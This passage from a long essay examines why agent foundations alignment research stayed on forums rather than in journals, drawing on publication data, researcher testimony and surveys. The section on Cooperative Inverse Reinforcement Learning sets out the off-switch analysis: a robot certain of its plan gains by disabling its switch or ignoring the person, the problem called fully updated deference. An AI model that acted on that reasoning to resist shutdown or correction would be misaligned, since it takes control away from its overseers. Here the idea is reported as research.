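*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses these conditions to prove a theorem about translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two regions but explain them with different latent variables, both of which satisfy mediation. If Alice's variable is also redundant, Bob's is guaranteed to determine it, whichever variable he uses. This is because each region contains the information in Alice's variable, and Bob's variable must contain any information the regions share in order to satisfy mediation.

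Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the complete state of either region as his variable, since once he knows it, that region provides no further information about the other. Alice's guarantee must hold whichever region he uses, so each region alone must determine her variable.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved approximate versions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and records the majority side in each batch. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, both batches will almost certainly have more heads than tails. At 51 percent, the majorities will differ nearly 40 percent of the time. But if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, only 2 percent of coins are within one percentage point of fair, so the majority in one batch usually predicts the majority in the other.

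Information theorists had studied both conditions in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the information someone could work out from either of two variables alone, and Aaron Wyner measured the information needed to make the two independent. An exact natural latent exists when the two quantities are equal. Wentworth and Lorell mainly added the link to translation between minds, which neither measure was about.

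The most thorough criticism of the program appeared on LessWrong two years before the paper. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separated the program's claims, wrote formal proofs for several of Wentworth's results and criticized his methods. They objected that his definitions depended on how one divided the world into variables, that his theorems concerned infinitely large systems, and that several key claims had no theoretical support. They also worried that more than three years of work had produced no major experiments, even though the central hypothesis was about what real minds do.

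Wentworth agreed with much of this. He defended his informal style by saying that formalizing an idea too early can mean formalizing the wrong one. He also said that academia puts more weight on making work defensible than is good for finding the truth. Working informally may be a reasonable way to search for a theory, but it leaves an outside specialist with little to check. Chan, Lang and Jenner had to supply some of the proofs before they could assess the results. They did much of a journal referee's work, so a forum can sometimes provide careful review, though here it came years after the first posts.

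The 2025 paper answers some of the criticisms. Its definitions are precise, its proofs cover finite systems, and its theorems allow for small errors. It deals with the choice of variables by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide up their observations, which leaves open whether a person and an AI system would. It reports no new experiments on neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell gave their LessWrong profiles where academics usually list a university.

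Academics are interested in the subject. Wentworth and Lorell cite research by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who found in 2024 that different neural networks tend to develop similar internal representations. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page, part of a survey of alignment research, lists that study beside Wentworth's work and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on the agenda. With so few people, uptake may have been low partly because there was little finished work to use. Wentworth and Lorell's paper is only 13 months old, too recent to judge how its venue has affected its spread. If academics continue to ignore it, the lack of an academic co-author will be one plausible reason.

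### Selection theorems and world models

Wentworth also proposed searching for what he called selection theorems. Evolution, training and markets all favor some agents over others, and a selection theorem would show what internal structure an agent must have to survive such a process. This might include goals, a model of the world or several subagents. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) covers this program along with the behavior of bacteria and financial markets, two of his examples of possible agents.

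In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth thought their theorem proved much less than this, and he posted a stronger version on LessWrong in 2021. In his version, an agent stores a summary of what it has seen and only later learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the summary must preserve everything the agent has learned about the state of the system.

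Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved related results in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), which they presented at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They showed that an agent that continues to choose well after many kinds of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If it chooses perfectly, the model must be exact.

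Richens and Everitt wrote *General agents contain world models* (2025) with David Abel and Alexis Bellot and presented it at ICML, another leading conference. The paper concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, and its proof shows how to extract a world model from such an agent by offering it pairs of goals. To learn how often the agent expects a button to open a door, for example, we ask it to press the button 100 times and let it choose between having the door open at most *k* times and having it open more than *k* times. A capable agent chooses the goal that is more likely to be met. If it prefers "more than *k*" until *k* reaches about 70 and then switches, it behaves as if the door opens about 70 percent of the time. More presses make the estimate more precise, even for an agent that sometimes chooses badly.

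These theorems closely match part of Wentworth's question. Like his version of the regulator theorem, they show what an agent must have learned if it succeeds across many tasks. But Richens and his co-authors start with an agent that already performs well, while Wentworth also wanted to know what kinds of agents evolution or training would produce. Their theorems show how to recover a model from an agent's choices, but not where the agent stores it or in what form. Wentworth hoped for theorems about that internal structure, and about goals as well as knowledge.

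Other researchers took up the ICML paper quickly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended it eight months later to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on Alibaba's Qwen language models, cites the ICML paper as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and gives this as a reason to train language models to predict the results of actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites both papers. Language model training is a very different field from agent foundations, so the ICML paper has spread more broadly than any of the four forum-first frameworks.

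The comparison is strong evidence against one version of the subject-matter explanation, because it shows that machine learning researchers will read theorems about what any capable agent must be like, at least when the theorems concern world models, which many of them already want to build. It doesn't show which of the other factors mattered most, because Richens and Everitt published at large refereed conferences, used the vocabulary of causal inference and reinforcement learning, and worked at a famous laboratory. They also had ties to the alignment community. Their 2024 paper cites earlier work on identifying agents that they wrote with Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the MIRI paper that most impressed an Open Philanthropy reviewer.

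Wentworth's term "selection theorems" has since appeared in the same literature, in the subtitle of *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), where it refers to results about decisions under uncertainty. The paper cites both DeepMind results and a 2026 preprint on world models by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, who has also worked on agent foundations.

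## What researchers on both sides report

Publication records can show that an idea stayed on a forum, but rarely why. Alignment researchers have often explained why they write posts instead of papers, and several academics have described their dealings with the forums. Their accounts are good evidence of what discouraged them, but much weaker evidence of how their work would have fared in another venue, since few of them tried both.

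### The cost of turning a post into a paper

In 2022, alignment researchers on LessWrong debated whether more of their posts belonged on arXiv. Supporters pointed out that Google Scholar would then list the work, that arXiv's newsletters and recommendation tools would bring new readers, and that a paper could collect citations, which attract more readers. In a machine learning paper, citing a preprint also looks more credible than citing a post. A former research consultant said that, when summarizing evidence for governments and companies, they had almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and similar databases did not list.

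One skeptic replied that a search for a topic in AI safety already brings up LessWrong and the Alignment Forum first, and that a web page is easier to search than a PDF. This may be true for people who know the field's vocabulary, but a statistician searching a scholarly database for work on imprecise probability would probably not have found Kosoy and Appel's posts.

Rice and Manheim's paper is the best-documented case of a post being turned into a paper. Rice logged 89 hours on the conversion, and Manheim estimated that he spent 20 to 60. Manheim thought the additional text, figures and citations improved the work, but he saw no such value in adopting a scholarly tone or struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, a typesetting system.

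The burden depends on how long the research itself took. If a project needs *r* hours of research and *c* hours of conversion, then writing everything up as papers reduces the number of projects a researcher can finish by the fraction

*c* ÷ (*r* + *c*).

Manheim gave rough figures for two other papers. One grew out of Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The post took well under 300 hours, and turning it into a paper took about 100. Even if the post had taken the full 300, the conversion would have been 25 percent of the total time. The other paper was a long report that modeled arguments about AI risk. It took at least 1,000 hours, and the final editing added only a few dozen, less than 5 percent of the total. These figures cover preprints, and peer review would take more time. They suggest that the extra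 time is a much better reason to skip writing up a quick idea than a large, finished project.

The Goodhart paper also did well. Manheim reported seven citations in its first year and 50 more by 2022. Longterm Wiki listed 39 for *Logical Induction* in 2026, although the two counts probably come from different indexes. Neither Manheim nor Garrabrant listed a university affiliation on the Goodhart paper, and they never submitted it to a journal. The paper stood out because its subject matters to anyone who sets targets and readers could follow its argument without much mathematics. Manheim thought the exposure had made it worthwhile to turn the post into a paper. He may be right, but nobody knows how many people would have cited the post.

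Some researchers found it harder to get onto arXiv than its supporters had expected. Moderators rejected the post on neural networks for being a blog post. Its author then had it typeset in LaTeX for about $200, but the moderators rejected that version too, without explanation. They also rejected a series of posts on AI systems that resemble brains. Its author suspected that the layout, the casual tone or the unusual mix of subjects was the reason, and put the series on another repository. But the mathematician David Holmes had posted 28 papers without delay and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. Manheim had no trouble either, even with a paper he later called poorly researched.

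Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, advised researchers not to submit anything that took less than about 300 hours to create, and to copy the format of the large machine learning conferences. He said that one arXiv moderator had liked the content of the neural network post, so he blamed the formatting. If he was right, the moderators were enforcing academic conventions more than judging the research, which is still a barrier for forum authors but one they can learn to get past.

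### Krueger's conversations

David Krueger, an AI researcher who now teaches at the University of Montreal, wrote *Publish or perish* in 2023 after urging people who worked on AI safety outside universities and the large AI companies to publish at machine learning conferences. They replied that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to. When he said that strangers might have valuable expertise, they answered that they did not know how to write machine learning papers. When he suggested they learn or hire help, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. He concluded that funders should make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read.

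*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, later repeated these answers as the three reasons that researchers outside academia tend to give. The article adds no new testimony, and Krueger had claimed less, calling his post a brief, stylized account of a few conversations. The researchers he spoke with described a small network that met its own needs, a lack of practice in academic writing, and a shortage of time. None of them told him that academics would find their questions uninteresting or that referees would reject their papers.

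Krueger also offered a more cynical explanation, that researchers who do not publish protect themselves from competition because anyone who wants to enter the area has to come to them. Several commenters disagreed. One noted that a newcomer needs only a link to the Alignment Forum, which is free to read, while many journals charge for access. Another thought that researchers either judged the burden of academic publishing correctly or exaggerated it because academic formatting is boring. Another objection was that an author who publishes only on LessWrong risks losing credit to someone who writes the idea up as a paper. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of people's behavior, not accusing them of bad motives. His evidence can't show whether researchers want to avoid competition or are just reluctant to do tedious work.

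The longest argument was about how much time publishing takes away from research. One commenter, an alignment researcher who works on neuroscience, estimated that for some projects, getting into a machine learning conference would cut research and technical discussion by half or more. By the formula above, a loss of half means turning the research into a conference paper takes as long as the research itself. He compared the field to climate modeling, where he wanted specialists to spend most of their time improving their models in their own jargon. He thought academics who already cared about alignment would write for outsiders anyway, and that good ideas would reach everyone else through them.

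Manheim replied that publication is a public good whose benefits go mostly to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The commenter countered that grants, jobs and status reward publication, and that academics put these rewards ahead of real progress. Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different people. A professor gains a great deal from another refereed paper, while someone whose salary comes from a donor worried about AI risk, and whose colleagues all read the Alignment Forum, gains very little. Agent foundations researchers were mostly in the second position, as MIRI's own grants showed.

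### Readers that each venue provides

The same commenters disagreed about how much useful criticism an author loses by staying on a forum. Manheim argued that an author can easily believe they are making progress on work that referees would quickly "demolish" as incomplete or as a duplicate of something the author had never heard of. He wrote for both kinds of venue and said that reviewed papers forced him to think more clearly. As a compromise, he recommended putting the paper on arXiv, submitting it to a journal for the feedback, and deciding afterward whether to finish the process.

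The neuroscience researcher had published no refereed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. He contacted neuroscientists directly instead, and believed that far more of them knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time writing papers. Authors sometimes told him that, apart from close collaborators and referees, he might be the first person to read their paper in detail. A refereed paper evidently isn't guaranteed a wider audience, but its referees will read it, which may be more expert reading than many posts receive. Manheim thought most people could not rely on the researcher's approach, because he was unusually energetic and had a doctorate.

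Academic readers' reactions are more direct evidence. One commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had good reasons for rejecting the work, which supports the venue explanation because they used publication as a sign of quality. Others could not judge the work because it was not connected closely enough to mathematics or code, a problem that releasing the same text as a PDF would not have fixed. Another commenter, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning research, found LessWrong research harder to understand than academic papers, despite disliking how academics write to impress reviewers.

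The discussion also included a counterexample, the economist Robin Hanson, who has about 100 academic publications and has written some 3,000 blog posts. A longtime reader argued that the posts had influenced many more people than his papers had, and that few of those people could name even his first article on prediction markets. Forums and blogs can clearly spread ideas widely, but Hanson's readers are a general audience. At most a few hundred specialists could extend logical induction, and many of them look for new work in journals and on arXiv.

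Association with LessWrong may also put off academics who do find a post. According to Transformer, Krueger wrote that some established researchers see its users as overconfident beginners. His examples of claims that gave this impression included the ideas that AI systems will be rational agents and that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. Both ideas are close to the center of agent foundations. An author could avoid the association by publishing on arXiv, as one participant in the 2022 debate recommended for this reason, but academics could still object to the unfamiliar idea itself.

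### Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning on LessWrong

Academics have also complained of being misread. Around 2025, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued on Twitter that LessWrong's culture keeps out people with academic training. He was discussing his paper almost a decade after it came out, so his memories may have shifted, but several participants in the original debates joined the exchange and could dispute them.

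The robot in the paper's model learns what a person wants while acting, for instance by watching what she does. A later paper by Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues used this approach to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If the person knows which is true and would stop a bad plan, the expected values are:

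go ahead: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

let the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone while it is unsure what the person wants, but it loses its reason to do so if it becomes certain. A robot that knows its plan is worth 10 gets 10 whether or not it disables the switch, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by ignoring her. People around MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. They concluded that uncertainty about goals could not be a general solution to alignment, because a sufficiently capable system would eventually learn nearly everything it needed to know.

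Hadfield-Menell said he agreed with this and had never claimed otherwise. The strongest claim he could find in the work on off switches was that "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives makes designs safer. He had meant the original paper as a precise language for describing alignment problems and comparing proposed solutions. For about five years, he said, LessWrong users repeatedly approached him at conferences, and even visited his laboratory, to explain that his model did not solve alignment. He found these conversations exhausting and had more success explaining the idea to other academics. He also described an economist who had posted about a theoretical paper on alignment. Commenters attacked the paper's assumptions instead of asking what followed from them, and as far as Hadfield-Menell knew, the economist never worked on alignment again. He would not name the economist,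 so nobody could check the story.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that its users had given the idea a great deal of attention, writing more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought readers had good reason to treat it as a proposed solution because Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's much better-known co-author, had presented it that way to the public. He searched the site for a comment in which Hadfield-Menell corrected the misunderstanding and found none. Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there. He said he had explained himself in person many times, and the way prominent users treated other academics had convinced him that posting would be a waste of effort.

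Lawrence Chan, a critic of natural abstractions who had worked at Russell's center at Berkeley, took a position between the two sides. He agreed that LessWrong had discussed the idea a lot, but not very well or charitably. He guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper, and he partly blamed MIRI for how it had described the work. But he said that he had learned the correct interpretation from Hadfield-Menell in about 2017 and had never written it up. Rohin Shah, also from Berkeley, had stated it clearly in a series of forum posts, but the confusion continued. Chan estimated that someone like him could have improved the discussion with about 25 hours of work, by using the model to analyze proposals that LessWrong readers already cared about.

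Post counts measure understanding no better than citation counts do. People could write a hundred posts about Russell's public statements without addressing Hadfield-Menell's question. Habryka's best defense is that readers may reasonably consider everything a paper's authors say about it. Hadfield-Menell wanted people to judge the paper by its text, as anonymous referees are supposed to do. Each was defending the norm of his own venue. A reader who follows Habryka's norm learns more about what the authors believe, but may criticize a claim the paper does not make.

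LessWrong readers mistook the framework for a solution to alignment, and machine learning reviewers made a similar mistake with a later paper based on it. Chan recalled that they treated the paper as a proposed algorithm and harshly criticized it for not being a good one. He called the share of reviewers who understood the difference between a framework and an algorithm embarrassingly low. Hadfield-Menell also complained that many academics engaged only superficially with the original paper because it took Bostrom and Yudkowsky's ideas seriously. Frameworks seem easy to misjudge in any venue, particularly when readers expect a different kind of contribution. Open Philanthropy's reviewers and MIRI had a similar disagreement in 2016 about what the papers on logical uncertainty were for.

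Michael Cohen, who has also published academic work on alignment, joined the exchange with a milder complaint. He had designed an idealized agent and proved that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. LessWrong users noted, correctly, that nobody could run the agent and that its assumptions were unrealistic, but they showed no interest in whether anyone could fix these problems. Habryka thought the paper had been too dense and offered to help present it more accessibly. Academics say the same about agent foundations posts. Cohen had posted a version on LessWrong himself, so moving a paper to a forum or a post to arXiv does not seem to help much if the intended readers cannot easily follow it.

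Damon Sasi, who took LessWrong's side, identified the main weakness in Hadfield-Menell's account, which is that Hadfield-Menell had never posted on the site and so had no evidence of what would have happened if he had. Hadfield-Menell said that people often came around after talking with him in person. A clear post might have worked just as well, or it might have brought him many more arguments. Forum authors who are sure that journals would have ignored them lack the same kind of evidence. Hadfield-Menell's testimony is strongest on his own behavior. He said that his experience affected how often he cited LessWrong and whether he recommended it to his students. For a theory that needs academics to pass it on, losing one professor's students may matter more than losing a few citations.

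### Surveys and interviews

All of these people chose to take part in a public argument, and people with bad experiences probably have more reason to do so. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by selecting their respondents. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes a pilot study that Gates ran with Collin Burns, using authors chosen at random from three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

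Participants preferred technical introductions written by and for machine learning researchers over philosophical ones. Their favorite was "More is Different for AI" by Jacob Steinhardt, who had been an Open Philanthropy adviser in 2016. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the danger of AI systems seeking power came last. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. They disliked speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

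Machine learning researchers rated Steinhardt's introduction above all the other texts, even though it was a series of blog posts. This result favors the explanations based on writing and subject matter, with several qualifications. Gates and Burns told the participants who had written each text, so Steinhardt's reputation may have helped him. Everyone was supposed to read the texts in the same order, and Carlsmith's and Cotra's, which got the lowest ratings, were also the most direct about catastrophe. The study also didn't measure whether the participants would have found the posts by themselves, which is where the choice of venue could matter most.

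The sample was too small to separate texts with similar ratings. Steinhardt's average score for being liked was 5.7 and the runner-up's, for a talk by Gates, was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28,

which is almost as large as the difference of 0.3. The overall preference for technical material is more believable than any single place in the ranking. Gates and Burns included no papers on agent foundations, so their result applies to such work only by analogy. Logical induction is highly technical but offers little empirical evidence, and it is hard to guess which of these would have mattered more to the participants.

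Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022 about risks from advanced AI. Five to six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is a large effect for a single conversation, and it fits the idea that academics learn about alignment mainly through people. But the researchers reported the effect themselves, and no comparison group spent the same amount of time reading a paper or post. They had also agreed to a long interview, so they may have been more open to the subject than their colleagues.

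Conversation seems to be important inside the field as well. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, about how the field's main ideas fit together. According to the introduction, interviews were necessary because many of the ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. The interviewer avoided technical concepts, so the project can't show how much of agent foundations remained unwritten. But if many ideas there were also unwritten, comparing posts with papers misses them.

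*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes four mechanisms by which ideas about AI safety develop and spread: online community-building, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. It counts web forums as part of community-building, together with career advice. On this account, forums recruit and train people as well as publish their work, so moving all the research to journals would not have replaced everything the forums did. A talk on the project, hosted by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, emphasized how members of the community had spread into the technology industry, universities and policy organizations, where they could carry ideas to people who never read the forums. The paper did not test whether one mechanism worked better than another.

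Surveys of AI experts have seldom measured respondents' familiarity with AI safety research, and none of the studies above included questions about logical induction, functional decision theory or any other framework. In a short survey, researchers could ask logicians and learning theorists whether they had heard of a given framework, and where, then give half of them the forum version and half the paper. The answers would show whether specialists find the work, and comparing the two groups would show whether the version they read makes a difference.

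### Speed, trust and the incentive to stay inside

Interviewed for Transformer's article on insularity, Krueger said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how neural networks work, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to convert them to a religion. These attitudes would have reduced the readership of any alignment paper in 2016, whoever wrote it and wherever it appeared. They have since weakened. Saphra described safety as extremely popular among computer science students, so a paper published today has a friendlier audience than *Logical Induction* did.

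Researchers who stay outside academia most often mention speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considered a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center suggested that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might not want to spend time writing papers. Hobbhahn's point about delay applies better to experiments on the latest language model than to agent theory, since finite factored sets would have been just as true and useful three months later. Hilton's point is about the hours spent writing, so it also applies to theorists who expect AI to advance quickly.

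Machine learning academics have partly given up on the traditional process too. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before they appear at a conference. If so, LessWrong differs from academic machine learning less in peer review than in audience. A preprint shared among machine learning researchers reaches thousands of potential users before any referee approves it, while a preprint on decision theory has no comparable audience.

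Alex Altair, an independent researcher who works on agent foundations, reported that when he chose applicants for his new team, Dovetail, he found it much easier to take people he already knew, because he had to vet strangers from scratch. A published record would make strangers easier to vet, and journals provide one, whereas forums do so mostly for their own members. His remark concerns hiring, but it helps explain why the people who extend a theory so often already know its authors.

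Insularity also occurs in experimental research. Transformer also reported complaints from natural language processing researchers about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. The researchers said the newcomers did not engage with academic venues and tended to reinvent existing methods. The two groups failed to connect even though academics had worked on the same questions for years and the newcomers could test their ideas by experiment. This kind of separation can therefore happen without an unusual subject, although an unusual subject could make it worse.

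### Whether outsiders can judge agent foundations

Writers on LessWrong have recently returned to the question of who can evaluate this research, which troubled Open Philanthropy's staff in 2016. Altair wrote that he found it hard to imagine how experiments would be relevant to his work. He compared agent foundations to the theory of computation, where people who have the concept of a computing machine can discover a great deal about its limits by thinking.

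A critic objected that this gives researchers no way to find out if their mathematics fails to describe real agents. The critic argued that most elegant mathematics has no practical use, that people tend to remember the exceptions, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalize. The critic wanted the theory to explain which parts of human behavior resemble an ideal agent's and which do not, and to make predictions about existing AI systems, which are easy to test. A defender listed ideas that began as thought experiments or mathematics, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity and Turing's machines. The critic replied that physicists later tested such theories against observations.

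Others argued that the relevant experiments are impossible because superintelligent systems don't exist yet, and that studying today's systems could be misleading. This is a reasonable argument for doing theory, but it makes the theory harder for outsiders to assess. If neither current AI systems nor humans count as a test, a specialist from another field can check the proofs but must take the importance of the results on trust. Academics might accept that from pure mathematicians, because they don't claim that their theorems will make AI safe.

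In 2026, a LessWrong writer who had studied French philosophy at college compared parts of agent foundations to the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who expressed obscure ideas in algebraic symbols. The writer liked the site as a place for early ideas but thought they were hard to tell apart from the finished research posted there. People often begin a post by stating how confident they are, and the writer suspected that this had become permission to say anything. The writer's main example was a series by Critch that starts with everyday boundaries, such as those between work and private life, and later defines them with a structure from probability theory. The formal version seemed to the writer more precise than the underlying idea justified.

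Commenters found weaknesses in the comparison. One said that the critic was accusing the field of being both too informal and too attached to formalism. Another listed Kosoy, Wentworth, Christiano and the work on logical induction as examples of a different style, and doubted that forum norms were responsible at all. In this commenter's limited experience, small groups did the research elsewhere and only posted the results on the forums. That would make personal connections more important than the website, but it does not answer the complaint about labeling. Outsiders can take a journal's acceptance as an imperfect sign that somebody has examined a paper as finished work, while LessWrong uses the same page design for a theorem and a sketch.

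One participant, who had given a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo, proposed a way to make the theory easier to judge. Researchers could ask whether ChatGPT's internal calculations resemble logical induction, whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian, or whether Claude's network contains natural abstractions. A machine learning researcher could work on any of these questions without first accepting the case for agent foundations, and a negative answer would be as interesting as a positive one. The participant considered turning the talk into a full post but was intimidated by how the people it criticized might react, and put the proposal in a comment instead.
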